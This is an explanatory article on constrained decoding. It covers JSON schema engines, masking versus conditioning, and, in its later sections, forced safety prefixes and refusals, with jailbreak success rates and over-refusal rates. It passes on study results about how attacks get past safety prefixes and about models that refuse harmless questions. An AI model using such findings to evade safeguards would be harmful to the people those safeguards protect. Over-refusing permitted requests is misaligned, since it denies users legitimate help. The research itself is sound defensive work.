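Suppose a schema describes a lottery ticket as a list of five different numbers. To enforce that they differ, an engine has to track which numbers the model has already written. An engine that cannot do this can either reject the schema or enforce everything except this rule. Rejecting the schema is annoying, but the developer learns about the problem immediately. An engine that ignores the rule will appear to work, because the model will probably write five different numbers most of the time, but nothing prevents `[7, 7, 7, 7, 7]`.

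Geng and colleagues call an engine under-constrained if it allows invalid output and over-constrained if it blocks valid output. In the terms used for masks above, an under-constrained engine is unsound and an over-constrained engine is incomplete.

Compliance rates can hide under-constraint. An engine that doesn't enforce the rule about different numbers still scores as compliant whenever the model's output happens to satisfy it, and a better model would raise the engine's score without any change to the mask. The benchmark also took only one response per schema, so it could miss violations that would appear in further responses.

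To test the engines without a model, the researchers used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, a collection of schemas with examples of valid and invalid data. They fed each example through an engine's mask one token at a time, as though a model had chosen those tokens. The engine passed a test case if it allowed every valid example and blocked every invalid one. This is much closer to the test with an opponent who controls the model's probabilities, because a single invalid example that gets through shows that the mask provides no guarantee for that schema.

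The suite has 45 categories, each covering one JSON Schema feature or a group of related features. The researchers removed unsuitable tests, such as those that needed files from the internet, which left 43 categories. The table gives the number of categories in which each kind of failure occurred at least once.

| Failure | Outlines | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema did not compile | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
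| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar accepted schemas in nearly every category but let invalid data through in 38 of them. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 categories and let invalid data through in only one. A category counts if even one of its tests failed, so XGrammar did not necessarily ignore 38 whole features. Still, a developer using XGrammar could not assume that a schema accepted without an error was being enforced.

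Geng and colleagues accept that an engine can legitimately loosen a schema if its developers are open about it. If a schema has 200 rules and the engine can't enforce one of them, enforcing the other 199 may be more useful than not running at all, especially if the application developer validates the result afterwards. But the application developer should make that choice, and can't if the engine silently drops the rule. A warning that names the rule would solve this problem.

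### Why the products fix the order of fields

Over-constraint, which means blocking outputs that the schema allows, is less dangerous for the program that reads the output, because everything the program receives is still valid. It can also be intentional. JSON Schema allows an object's fields in any order, but OpenAI's product writes them in the order the schema lists them, and Anthropic's writes the required fields first and the optional ones after.

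*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains why engines do this. Suppose an object has k required fields that may come in any order. The checker must track which fields the model has already written. There are 2^k possible sets, and each leaves different fields to write, so a finite automaton needs at least 2^k states. With 20 fields, that is more than a million. If the order is fixed, the checker only needs to track how many fields are finished, which gives 21 possibilities for 20 fields. *DConstrain* proves that switching to a context-free grammar does not avoid the exponential growth. The paper's method avoids it by recording the finished fields while the model is writing, instead of preparing for every combination in advance.

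Optional fields cause similar growth even when the order is fixed. Anthropic says each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, and it allows at most 24 across all strict schemas in a request. It also stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds. A developer who uses only supported features can therefore still get an error because the schema is too complex.

Fixing the order of the fields may make the model's answers worse. Cao and colleagues tested DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, on BFCL, a benchmark of function calls. Its accuracy was 37% when the fields had to follow a fixed order and 82% when any order was allowed. But DiffusionGemma fills in many positions at once, so the effect on Claude or GPT could be much smaller.

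### Retests in 2026

The engines in *JSONSchemaBench* date from late 2024, and their developers have released many versions since. XGrammar is especially important because vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, another program for running models, both include it. Its developers released a new generation, XGrammar-2, in May 2026. The accompanying paper, *XGrammar-2* (2026), measures speed on the schemas from *JSONSchemaBench* and reports that the engine prepares most of them within a millisecond. Speed matters because many of the earlier failures were timeouts, but these measurements don't show whether the masks are correct.

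The most detailed recent comparison of masks is Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, which tested XGrammar, llguidance (the engine inside Guidance) and dotjson. Picard's company, .txt, develops dotjson and so has a commercial interest in the results. He took 5,047 schemas from *JSONSchemaBench*, each with a known valid example, and went through the examples token by token, looking for tokens that some engines allowed and others blocked.

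When two engines disagreed, Picard let the more permissive one finish the text and then validated the result. In one of his examples, the schema requires a date and the text so far is `2026`. One engine allows a slash and writes `2026/05/26`. Dates in this format need hyphens, so that engine is wrong to allow the slash. If the finished text had been valid, the stricter engine would have been wrong to block it.

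| Engine | Schemas rejected | Tokens wrongly allowed | Tokens wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar 0.1.32 | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |
| llguidance 1.6.1 | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| dotjson 0.0.49 | 403 | 0 | 0 |

XGrammar and llguidance show the same trade-off as before. XGrammar rejected fewer than 1% of the schemas but wrongly allowed millions of tokens, while llguidance rejected about 8% and wrongly allowed very few. The totals overstate the problem because Picard counted every disputed token separately. If an engine doesn't enforce a rule about where a piece of text must end, much of the vocabulary may be wrong at that position, so a single mistake can add thousands to the total.

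The zeros for dotjson need more caution. The method can only find errors where the engines disagree, so it misses any mistake that all three share. Picard also left out disagreements that he classified as intentional, such as blocking unusual but technically valid email addresses. He classified about 3.4 million of dotjson's disagreements this way, along with 3.5 million of llguidance's and 5.1 million of XGrammar's. Many of these choices may be sensible, but they still depart from the schema, and Picard, who decided which ones to count, works for the company that sells dotjson. The results for XGrammar and llguidance are more convincing than dotjson's perfect score, because each wrong acceptance counted is supported by an example of invalid text.

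Picard argues that wrongly blocked tokens are the more worrying kind of error, because they can push a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given. On a set of function calls, Qwen3-14B answered 78.2% correctly without a mask, 75.8% with XGrammar, 75.3% with llguidance and 80.2% with dotjson. The differences are small, and the comparison comes from the same interested party, but the direction makes sense. A validator that catches invalid outputs still can't detect when the mask has prevented a better valid one.

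*STAGE* (2026) provides evidence from people who were not selling an engine. It is mainly about training models to turn documents into JSON, which it compares with constrained decoding. XGrammar, running inside vLLM, accepted 798 of the 851 test schemas. The other 53 used unsupported rules, including one that requires all items in a list to be different. On the accepted schemas, the small model Qwen3-4B followed the schema 92.1% of the time without constrained decoding and 95.2% with it.

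With a correct mask, 100% of finished responses would have followed their schemas. Truncation cannot explain much of the shortfall, because truncated JSON is normally unreadable and only 0.2% of the responses with the mask were unreadable. Most failures must therefore have been complete JSON that broke the schema, so the engine had accepted schemas that it did not fully enforce.

Other experiments went better. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that constrained decoding eliminated structural failures in the small models it covers. Collura and colleagues tested three models on json-mode-eval, a set of JSON tasks. Their own decoder, which takes the remaining tokens into account, always produced valid output with all three. None of the other methods did, although most did better than unconstrained decoding with the two Llama models. The third model,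 Qwen2.5-7B, was already good at following schemas, and the other methods helped it less consistently.

Hosted products are harder to check in this way. Picard and *JSONSchemaBench* could inspect the masks of engines that ran locally, but a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic sees only the finished response. The customer can count the valid responses, but that count partly reflects how well the model follows schemas without help. With Anthropic's capitalization problem, for example, a customer whose test responses all happened to have the right capitals would have had to learn from Anthropic that the mask was looser than the schema.

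## Does a valid format make the content right or safe?

A schema fixes which fields an answer has and what kind of value goes in each, but not whether the values are correct. Suppose an invoice is for $5,000 and the model writes `"total": 500`. The schema requires a number and 500 is a number, so the response is valid. In Dang and Ermon's test of function calls, all the constrained outputs had a valid format, but more than a quarter were wrong.

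A constraint can cover more than format if a program can check it. Nagy and colleagues also used their method to make models write programs equivalent to a reference program under a fixed set of rewriting rules. Every program the method returns does what the reference does, so if the reference calculates sales tax wrongly, the new program will too. A similar check on the invoice would need a program that already had the correct total, which would make it unnecessary to ask a model for that total.

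### When the schema has no "unknown"

Suppose a clinic uses a model to copy data from referral letters into a database. The schema requires a blood type and accepts only the eight common ones. One letter doesn't mention blood type. Without a mask, the model would write "not stated" with probability 0.96, "O+" with 0.02, and "A+" and "B+" with 0.01 each. (The numbers are invented, and each value counts as one token.) The mask removes "not stated" and rescales the rest, so the model now writes "O+" half the time and "A+" and "B+" a quarter of the time each.

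The database receives a valid blood type. Nothing in the record shows that the model had put 96% of its probability on there being no answer.

The schema therefore forces even a model that reads the letter perfectly to give a blood type when the letter doesn't state one. Adding "unknown" to the list solves part of the problem by allowing the model to write that instead. Whether it does so depends on the model's behaviour, which the clinic would have to test on letters with no blood type. It should also test letters that do state the blood type, since a model may choose "unknown" too often.

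### Masking is not the same as conditioning

A mask rescales the model's probabilities at every token. This can produce very different probabilities for whole outputs than conditioning on validity, which removes the invalid outputs and rescales once over whole outputs, so the valid ones keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. The model then reaches a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Out of 1,000 responses without a mask, 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and 90 of those are valid. Only 9 of the 99 valid responses, or about 9%, start with A.

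The mask allows both A and B at the first step because a valid ending is possible after either, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. The mask then blocks the invalid endings, which leaves only endings that the model gave a very low probability.

| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a valid ending | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Valid responses per 1,000 without a mask | 9 | 90 |
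| Share of outputs under conditioning | 9% | 91% |
| Share of outputs under masking | 90% | 10% |

The gap would be even larger if the probability of a valid ending after A were one in a million. Conditioning would almost eliminate A, but masking would still choose it 90% of the time. The two methods give the same probabilities when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending, or when the whole output is a single token, such as a yes-or-no label.

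The effect also appears with real models. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1. Without a grammar, the model did this about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1, plus the single string `00000`, and only 30% of the outputs ended with a 1. The model wrote 0 as the first digit about half the time, and after that the grammar allowed only `00000`, which breaks the instruction.

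*Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), which introduced JSONSchemaBench, gives a hypothetical example closer to everyday use. A model is about to answer a math problem with "89,000", but the schema requires a plain number, so the mask blocks the comma. The correct output would be `89000`. But the mask has forced the model into a sequence it would rarely have produced by itself, and it may write `890000`, which also fits the schema.

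### Grammar-aligned decoding and its cost

Grammar-aligned decoding is Park and colleagues' name for sampling valid outputs in the proportions that conditioning would give. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the program generates responses without a mask until one is valid. This takes about ten attempts on average in the example with A and B, but it could take millions with a strict grammar and a long output.

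The alternative is to correct each token's probability as the model writes. For every allowed token, the program would need the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would produce a valid output. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality. Multiplying it by the token's own probability gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which rescale to the correct 9% and 91%. Ordinary masking in effect treats the expected future grammaticality as one for every allowed token. Calculating it exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is not feasible for a real model.

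Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns it from its earlier outputs. After each output, it records how much probability the mask removed at each token. Suppose the outputs in the example are two tokens long and the first one starts with A. ASAp now has the correct value of 0.01 for A but still assumes a value of 1 for B, so the chance of A on the next attempt falls from 90% to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%. Once it has also generated an output that starts with B, the chance of A reaches the correct 9%.

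Every ASAp output is valid because the mask still applies. Park and colleagues also prove that the estimates converge on the true values as the number of samples grows, if the model's responses eventually end. But the first sample is no better than with masking alone, and what the program learns for one prompt doesn't apply to another, so a company that needs one answer for each invoice would benefit little.

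Convergence can also be very slow. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each task, and on some tasks the outputs had barely moved closer to the target by the end. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but slows down if there are many errors, because it has to discover each one.

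Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, timed ASAp and masking on a set of small grammars for logical formulas. ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, and masking took 3.0 seconds. With a full grammar for the database language SQL, ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single output.

Their own method, SHIM, approximates conditioning with less computation. They generate 1,000 responses without a mask, check which are valid, and train a small model to predict validity from the parser's record and the next token. The simplest version with access to the parser's record took 2.5 seconds per output and was at least as close to the conditioned probabilities as masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. SHIM only adjusts tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to be valid. They measured how close the result comes to conditioning but did not prove it. *Constrained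 Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exact proportions by sampling without the usual mask and ruling out failures from earlier attempts. In a small trial by Özgü and colleagues, it still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

Even perfect conditioning would only reproduce the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which may favor wrong ones. On one of Park and colleagues' programming problems, ASAp produced a correct program in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, while masking did so in 12. On another, masking produced 363 correct programs and ASAp produced 69.

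### Does a mask make answers worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started a long argument about whether requiring a set format makes a model's answers worse. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks: solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of four names (Last Letter), and working out who holds what after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). The models generally did worse on these tasks in JSON mode than in free text. On classification tasks, they did about as well in JSON mode and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

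Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. Developers can prevent this by listing the reasoning first in a product that enforces field order.

Some of the other losses did not involve a mask. When Tam and colleagues prompted Claude 3 Haiku to answer in JSON, its score on GSM8K fell from 87% without specified fields to 23% with them. They recorded parsing errors in 60% of its JSON answers on this task, so many of the failures may have been unreadable answers rather than wrong ones.

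In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt blamed the prompts. He works for .txt, which makes dotjson, so he has the same commercial interest as Picard. He found that one JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without saying which tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. He also objected to using Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers. When he extracted answers from the same recorded free-text responses in three ways, accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

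Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and found small gains from the mask. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), a developer called Kurt's reply "very compelling" for that model but did not accept that structure is always harmless.

*Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* repeated the tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts and four engines. The table also includes Tam and colleagues' later test of GPT-4o mini with both OpenAI's Structured Outputs and the older JSON mode. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

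| Model and method | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, free text | 83.1 | 82.9 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, JSON mode | 76.0 | 76.4 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, Structured Outputs | 86.1 | 81.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, no mask (Kurt's rerun) | 73 | 41 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B, mask (Kurt's rerun) | 77 | 44 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no mask | 50.7 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, four engines | 51.2–54.0 | 52.6–55.9 | 81.6–83.8 |

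None of the four engines lowered the score on any task, but some of the gains are close to zero. The results also come from one small model and three tasks with very short answers, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. Guidance scored highest on all three tasks, and the researchers publish the benchmark through the Guidance project's code repository.

### A proof that masking does no harm

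Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that a mask cannot lower accuracy if it allows the correct answer and if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask.

The proof is short. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step of the correct answer. The mask divides the probability of each correct token by the Z for that step, so

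probability with the mask = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z can be greater than one, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. With greedy decoding, the mask changes no tokens if the model would have written the correct answer without it.

This is consistent with the example with A and B. Suppose there is one valid ending after each token and the correct answer starts with B. The model gives the correct answer 9% of the time without the mask and 10% with it, so the mask does no harm by this standard. Conditioning would have raised the figure to 91%.

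Without the mask, about 90% of the responses were invalid and a validator would have caught them, but with it, 90% were valid and wrong, so the validator would have accepted them. A developer who can make about ten attempts per answer would do far better to retry without the mask. The proof treats unreadable and wrong answers as equally bad, but a wrong answer is worse if the program acts on it.

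Nguyen and colleagues also mark a response as a failure if the prompt asks for JSON and the model puts correct JSON inside a code block. Under this strict rule, 0.2% of Gemma 2 9B's responses to GSM8K in JSON were readable without a mask, and it scored 0%. With the mask it scored 86.7%. Most of that improvement came from making responses readable, and a more forgiving parser might have achieved much of it.

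Other gains came from constraints that included information about the correct answer. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. A mask that enforced only the JSON format left the score unchanged. When the mask also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71%. In one case the model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the stricter mask restored the missing letter.

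The condition about reasoning matters in practice because a model that has to reason inside a JSON field may reason worse, and the proof doesn't cover that. Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% on Last Letter when it did all its reasoning inside JSON, and 65.2% when it reasoned freely first, with a mask used in both cases. The gap was even wider for Llama 3 8B, at 2% and 71%, but under three points for Qwen3.5-27B, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON. Because the effect varies so much between models, developers have to compare the two arrangements on the model they plan to use.

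### When the mask excludes good answers

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a mask that enforces TypeScript's type rules. Six models wrote programs with and without the mask, which lowered the share of programs that passed tests in almost every setting. For example, Qwen-2.5 32B's pass rate on the HumanEval benchmark fell from 82.3% to 72.3% at the lowest temperature.

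A model's output can become valid more often but correct less often. With the mask, the share of CodeLlama 34B's programs that satisfied the TypeScript compiler rose from 92.6% to 94.9%, but the share that passed the tests fell from 50.3% to 46.5%.

Biagiola and colleagues explain this in terms of three sets of programs: those the model tends to write, those the developer wants, and those the mask allows. Constraints help only if the three sets are aligned. This mask blocked some valid TypeScript, such as a function that uses another function defined later in the file. When a model was about to write such a program, the mask pushed it toward text it had given a low probability, and it often produced rambling output until it ran out of time or tokens.

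The result is compatible with the proof, because a programming problem has many correct answers. The mask makes each correct program it allows at least as likely as before, but it reduces the probability of the others to zero. If the model gives a high probability to one of the excluded programs, the total probability of a correct answer falls. Another experiment used masks for syntax alone. A complete mask, which allows every valid program, improved correctness by 2.5% (for a 32B model) to 54% (for a 2B model). Incomplete masks reduced correctness by up to 97%.

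Much of the dispute therefore comes from comparing different things. Tam and colleagues mostly compared free text with JSON, so the prompt and the format changed along with the decoding. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing a format. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, in *Lost in Formatting*, ran more than 280 experiments in which fine-tuned models extracted information from text. In some cases, changing only the output format moved the accuracy score by over 40%, and no format was best everywhere. Kurt and Nguyen and colleagues asked what happens when a developer has already chosen a format and switches the mask on. In that case, the developer can expect no loss of accuracy if the mask allows every correct answer, the reasoning stays the same and the response has room to finish.

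### A valid answer can still be harmful

Most schemas contain at least one text field, and an ordinary text field accepts any text, so the grammar guarantees nothing about the field's content. For example, `{"reply": "..."}` is valid whether the reply is a recipe or a threat.

A developer can replace the text field with a list of approved replies, so that no model can write anything else. This guarantee is useful, but an approved reply can still be harmful, because the mask controls only the reply and the harm also depends on the question. If a patient asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the schema allows only "Yes" or "No", a wrong "Yes" could put the patient in the hospital.

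Blocking particular words is weaker still. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still expressed the right sentiment 85.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% without this restriction. They see this as promising for content filters, because the model remains useful without the blocked words. But most of the meaning still got through, which is a problem if the developer wanted to block that meaning.

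The lack of an "unknown" option becomes more serious when the best response is a refusal. If a grammar doesn't allow refusals, the mask gives every outright refusal a probability of zero, however likely one would be without the mask. OpenAI and Anthropic let refusals override the schema, but a developer who runs an open model with a custom grammar has to provide for them.

If the grammar prevents a model from refusing, the model won't necessarily write something harmful. It may leave a text field empty or fill it with a harmless sentence, if the schema allows that. Whether it does so depends on the model's behaviour, and a refusal rate measured in ordinary chat is poor evidence of that, because the model was free to refuse in those tests. The developer needs to repeat the safety tests with the grammar switched on.

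Adding a `refusal` field as an alternative to the requested fields guarantees only that the model can refuse in a form the program can read. The model may still refuse less often than in free text, because its tendency to refuse may not fully carry over to the choice between two field names.

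## What does a model write after a forced safety prefix?

Developers who run their own models can also try to make a response safe by writing its first words. They might start every response with "Let's think about safety first." or "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and let the model continue. This guarantees the opening but not the continuation, where any harm would come.

### Splitting the chance of harm

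Suppose a user makes a harmful request. By the law of total probability, the chance of a harmful response splits into the cases with and without the prefix:

P(harm) = P(harm | prefix) × P(prefix) + P(harm | no prefix) × P(no prefix)

The vertical bar means "given". Forcing the prefix sets P(prefix) to one and P(no prefix) to zero for any model, so the second half of the formula disappears:

P(harm) = P(harm | prefix)

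The decoding program forces the safety sentence but does not control what the model writes after it. An opponent who sets the model's probabilities could make it follow that sentence with harmful text every time. The forced prefix therefore guarantees nothing about harm, and whether it makes a real model safer depends on how that model behaves.

An estimate of P(harm | prefix) from responses in which the model wrote the safety prefix by itself can be far from the harm rate when the prefix is forced. In an invented example, 20% of harmful requests are blatant and 80% are subtle. Without forcing, the model writes the prefix on every blatant request and on none of the subtle ones, and 5% of the responses with the prefix are harmful. Forcing adds the prefix to responses to subtle requests too, where it may work less well, with 30% of the responses harmful. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 0.05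 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25, or 25% instead of the estimated 5%.

For any single request, it doesn't matter whether the model or the developer wrote the prefix, because the model computes the same probabilities from the same text. The estimate goes wrong because forcing the prefix changes the mix of requests it appears on. The developer has to force the prefix on a representative set of requests and see what the model writes next.

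The result also applies only to the model tested: after an enforced refusal, an unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered harmfully 3.67% of the time and a maliciously fine-tuned copy 65%, according to Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*

### One to eight forced tokens

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested forced safety prefixes of one to eight tokens at the start of the reasoning trace. It used R1-7B and R1-8B, two small open models that DeepSeek made by training existing models on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The harmful requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Llama-Guard-3-8B, one of Meta's guard models, judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage it classified as harmful.

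| Forced prefix | Tokens | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.20 | 37.38 |
| Safety | 1 | 20.13 | 4.47 |
| Safety first | 2 | 22.68 | 3.83 |
| Safety first. | 3 | 25.88 | 3.51 |
| Think safety first. | 4 | 27.80 | 8.31 |
| Please think safety first. | 5 | 15.65 | 7.35 |
| Let's think safety first. | 6 | 25.88 | 9.90 |
| Let's think about safety. | 7 | 19.81 | 7.67 |
| Let's think about safety first. | 8 | 24.60 | 10.54 |

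The full sentence, "Let's think about safety first.", halved the rate of harmful answers on R1-7B and cut it by almost three-quarters on R1-8B. Out of StrongREJECT's 313 requests, the percentages correspond to a fall from 154 harmful answers to 77 on R1-7B and from 117 to 33 on R1-8B. This is a large improvement from a control that needs no training, but the judge still rated 77 of R1-7B's responses harmful, although they opened with that sentence.

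The single token "Safety" did better than the whole sentence on both models. On R1-7B the difference is 14 responses, which could easily be chance. On R1-8B there were 14 harmful answers with the single token and 33 with the sentence, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

Small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects. Adding "Please" to "Think safety first." reduced R1-7B's harmful answers from 87 to 49, but R1-8B's only from 26 to 23. "Safety first." with a period was the best prefix for R1-8B and one of the worst for R1-7B. A developer therefore can't choose a prefix by how safe it sounds, or assume that the best prefix for one model will suit another.

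Both models are small, and their safety training is weak enough that they answered more than a third of the requests harmfully without a prefix. A model with stronger safety training has less room to improve. An automated classifier judged the answers, and refusal wording can cause it to misclassify them. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general result that the rate of harmful answers fell a lot but did not reach zero.

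### Forcing the sentence or training it in

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) introduced the eight-token sentence in *SAFEPATH* as part of a training method. They trained R1-8B to begin its reasoning with the sentence when a request is harmful. The training used only 40 harmful requests and 40 math problems and took a minute and a half. They left the reasoning after the sentence untrained so that the model could still work through a problem normally.

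Forcing guarantees only that the prefix appears, and training the model to write it instead loses that guarantee. P(prefix) then depends on the model and may be less than one, although the training may also lower P(harm | prefix). On StrongREJECT, the trained R1-8B wrote the prefix sentence an average of 1.71 times per response, sometimes repeating it partway through its reasoning, but this average doesn't show that every response contained it.

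Jeung and colleagues describe their method in the title as "Preventing Harmful Reasoning". Their abstract says that it reduces R1-8B's harmful responses by up to 90.0% and "blocks 83.3% of jailbreak attempts" (attempts to get around a model's safety training). The 83.3% figure is the relative drop in the average success rate across five kinds of attack, from 52.6% to 8.8%. It understates the share of attempts that the trained model blocked, which was about 91%.

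The word "preventing" is harder to defend. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, the trained R1-8B still failed 26.3% of the time and R1-7B 27.5%. The paper lists "non-negligible attack success rates" of this kind among its limitations. R1-8B's harm score of 0.0 on StrongREJECT is based on only 60 of the benchmark's requests. A model that answered 3% of such requests harmfully would have about a 16% chance of giving no harmful answers to 60 of them.

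Yang and colleagues compared the forced sentence with SAFEPATH training on three models, including the newer Qwen3-8B. Besides StrongREJECT, they used WildJailbreak, which includes disguised harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a program. The first two result columns give the percentage of harmful answers, and the last gives over-refusal. Lower is better in all three.

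| Model | Safety sentence | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 49.2 | 52.7 | 13.2 |
| R1-7B | Forced | 24.6 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| R1-7B | Trained in | 6.4 | 17.6 | 54.8 |
| R1-8B | None | 37.3 | 50.8 | 5.2 |
| R1-8B | Forced | 10.5 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| R1-8B | Trained in | 2.6 | 0.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 5.8 | 39.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Forced | 0.3 | 18.4 | 6.0 |
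| Qwen3-8B | Trained in | 1.9 | 14.7 | 9.2 |

With the forced sentence, more than a third of R1-7B's answers on WildJailbreak were still harmful. Qwen3-8B with the forced sentence had a nearly perfect score on StrongREJECT, but 18.4% of its answers on WildJailbreak were harmful. A developer who tested only on StrongREJECT would have badly overestimated the model's safety.

Over-refusal rose on every model. Forcing the sentence made R1-8B refuse more than four times as many harmless questions as before. Training had a larger effect on both R1 models. After training, R1-8B almost stopped giving harmful answers on WildJailbreak, but it also refused three-quarters of the harmless questions on XSTest. Jeung and colleagues had used tests of math, science, coding and general knowledge to check that SAFEPATH preserved the models' abilities. Few such questions sound dangerous, so the tests were unlikely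 to reveal over-refusal.

Qwen3-8B had the best results overall. The forced sentence halved its harmful answers on WildJailbreak but raised over-refusal by 4.4 percentage points. Its scores on three of the four ability tests went up. The sentence may well be worth adding for a developer running that model.

### Larger models and other sentences

Jeung and colleagues also tested forcing the sentence without any training, on R1 models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Models of every size gave fewer harmful responses but still gave some. On the largest model, harmful responses to 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset fell from 32.0% to 16.2%, leaving about 160 harmful responses.

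On StrongREJECT, they report a harm score of 14.8 for R1-7B with the forced sentence, while Yang and colleagues report 24.6% for the same sentence and model. The smaller set of requests and a different judge, GPT-4o, could explain the gap. But the two papers give nearly the same scores for the unmodified models, which is surprising with different judges and makes the comparison harder to trust.

A forced opening can reduce harmful responses without mentioning safety. In the same experiments, a method called ZeroThink closed the reasoning trace as soon as it began, so the model answered without thinking. This reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails to 6.0%, well below the rate with the safety sentence. But the model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems fell from 63% to 30%, whereas with the safety sentence it fell to 60%.

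*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports tests of a different sentence, "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." Without it, R1 models refused fewer than 20% of the 200 harmful requests in XSTest. Forcing it at the start of the reasoning raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. The best combination on this test added a prompt that told the model to put safety first, and with it the 32-billion-parameter model refused about 75% of the harmful requests. The researchers call their method "not a panacea" and suggest it as an extra layer of protection, which these results support.

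The SAFEPATH sentence was much less effective in models that take images as well as text. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, found that forcing it reduced the average attack success rate from 44.01% to 31.75%. They counted an attack as successful if any of three responses contained harmful content in the reasoning trace or the answer. In one example, the trace begins with the safety sentence and moves directly to ways of carrying out a malicious request.

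In SafeThink, Ghosal and colleagues' own method, a guard model scores each step of the reasoning. The program rejects a step and inserts "Wait, think safely" only if the score falls below a threshold. This reduced the average attack success rate to 5.30%. Ghosal and colleagues write that keeping the score above the threshold is "sufficient for safety alignment". Their evidence is that GPT-4 judged about 90% of such responses safe, but most people would not call a system safe if one response in ten failed the check.

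### Forcing a refusal

A model forced to begin with "Let's think about safety first." can easily go on to either help or refuse. It is less likely to help after a refusal such as "I cannot fulfill", because people who write those words rarely go on to comply.

Forcing a response to begin with a refusal makes a harmful answer less likely, even in models without safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested base models, which have learned to predict text but not to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully. When its response was forced to begin with one of five refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the opening. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from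 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best on both models, and "I apologize" alone was much less effective.

Qi and colleagues write in their introduction that forcing a base model to begin its answer with "I cannot fulfill" is enough to make it "as safe as aligned models", meaning models with safety training. This is nearly true of Gemma, whose base model gave harmful answers 2.7% of the time with the prefix, compared with 2.1% for the safety-trained model without it. For Llama, the figures are 5.4% and 0%.

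A system that forces refusals also needs a way to let harmless requests through, or it would be useless. The defence in *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the forced refusal as a test.

1. The program forces an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and the model writes 50 more tokens.
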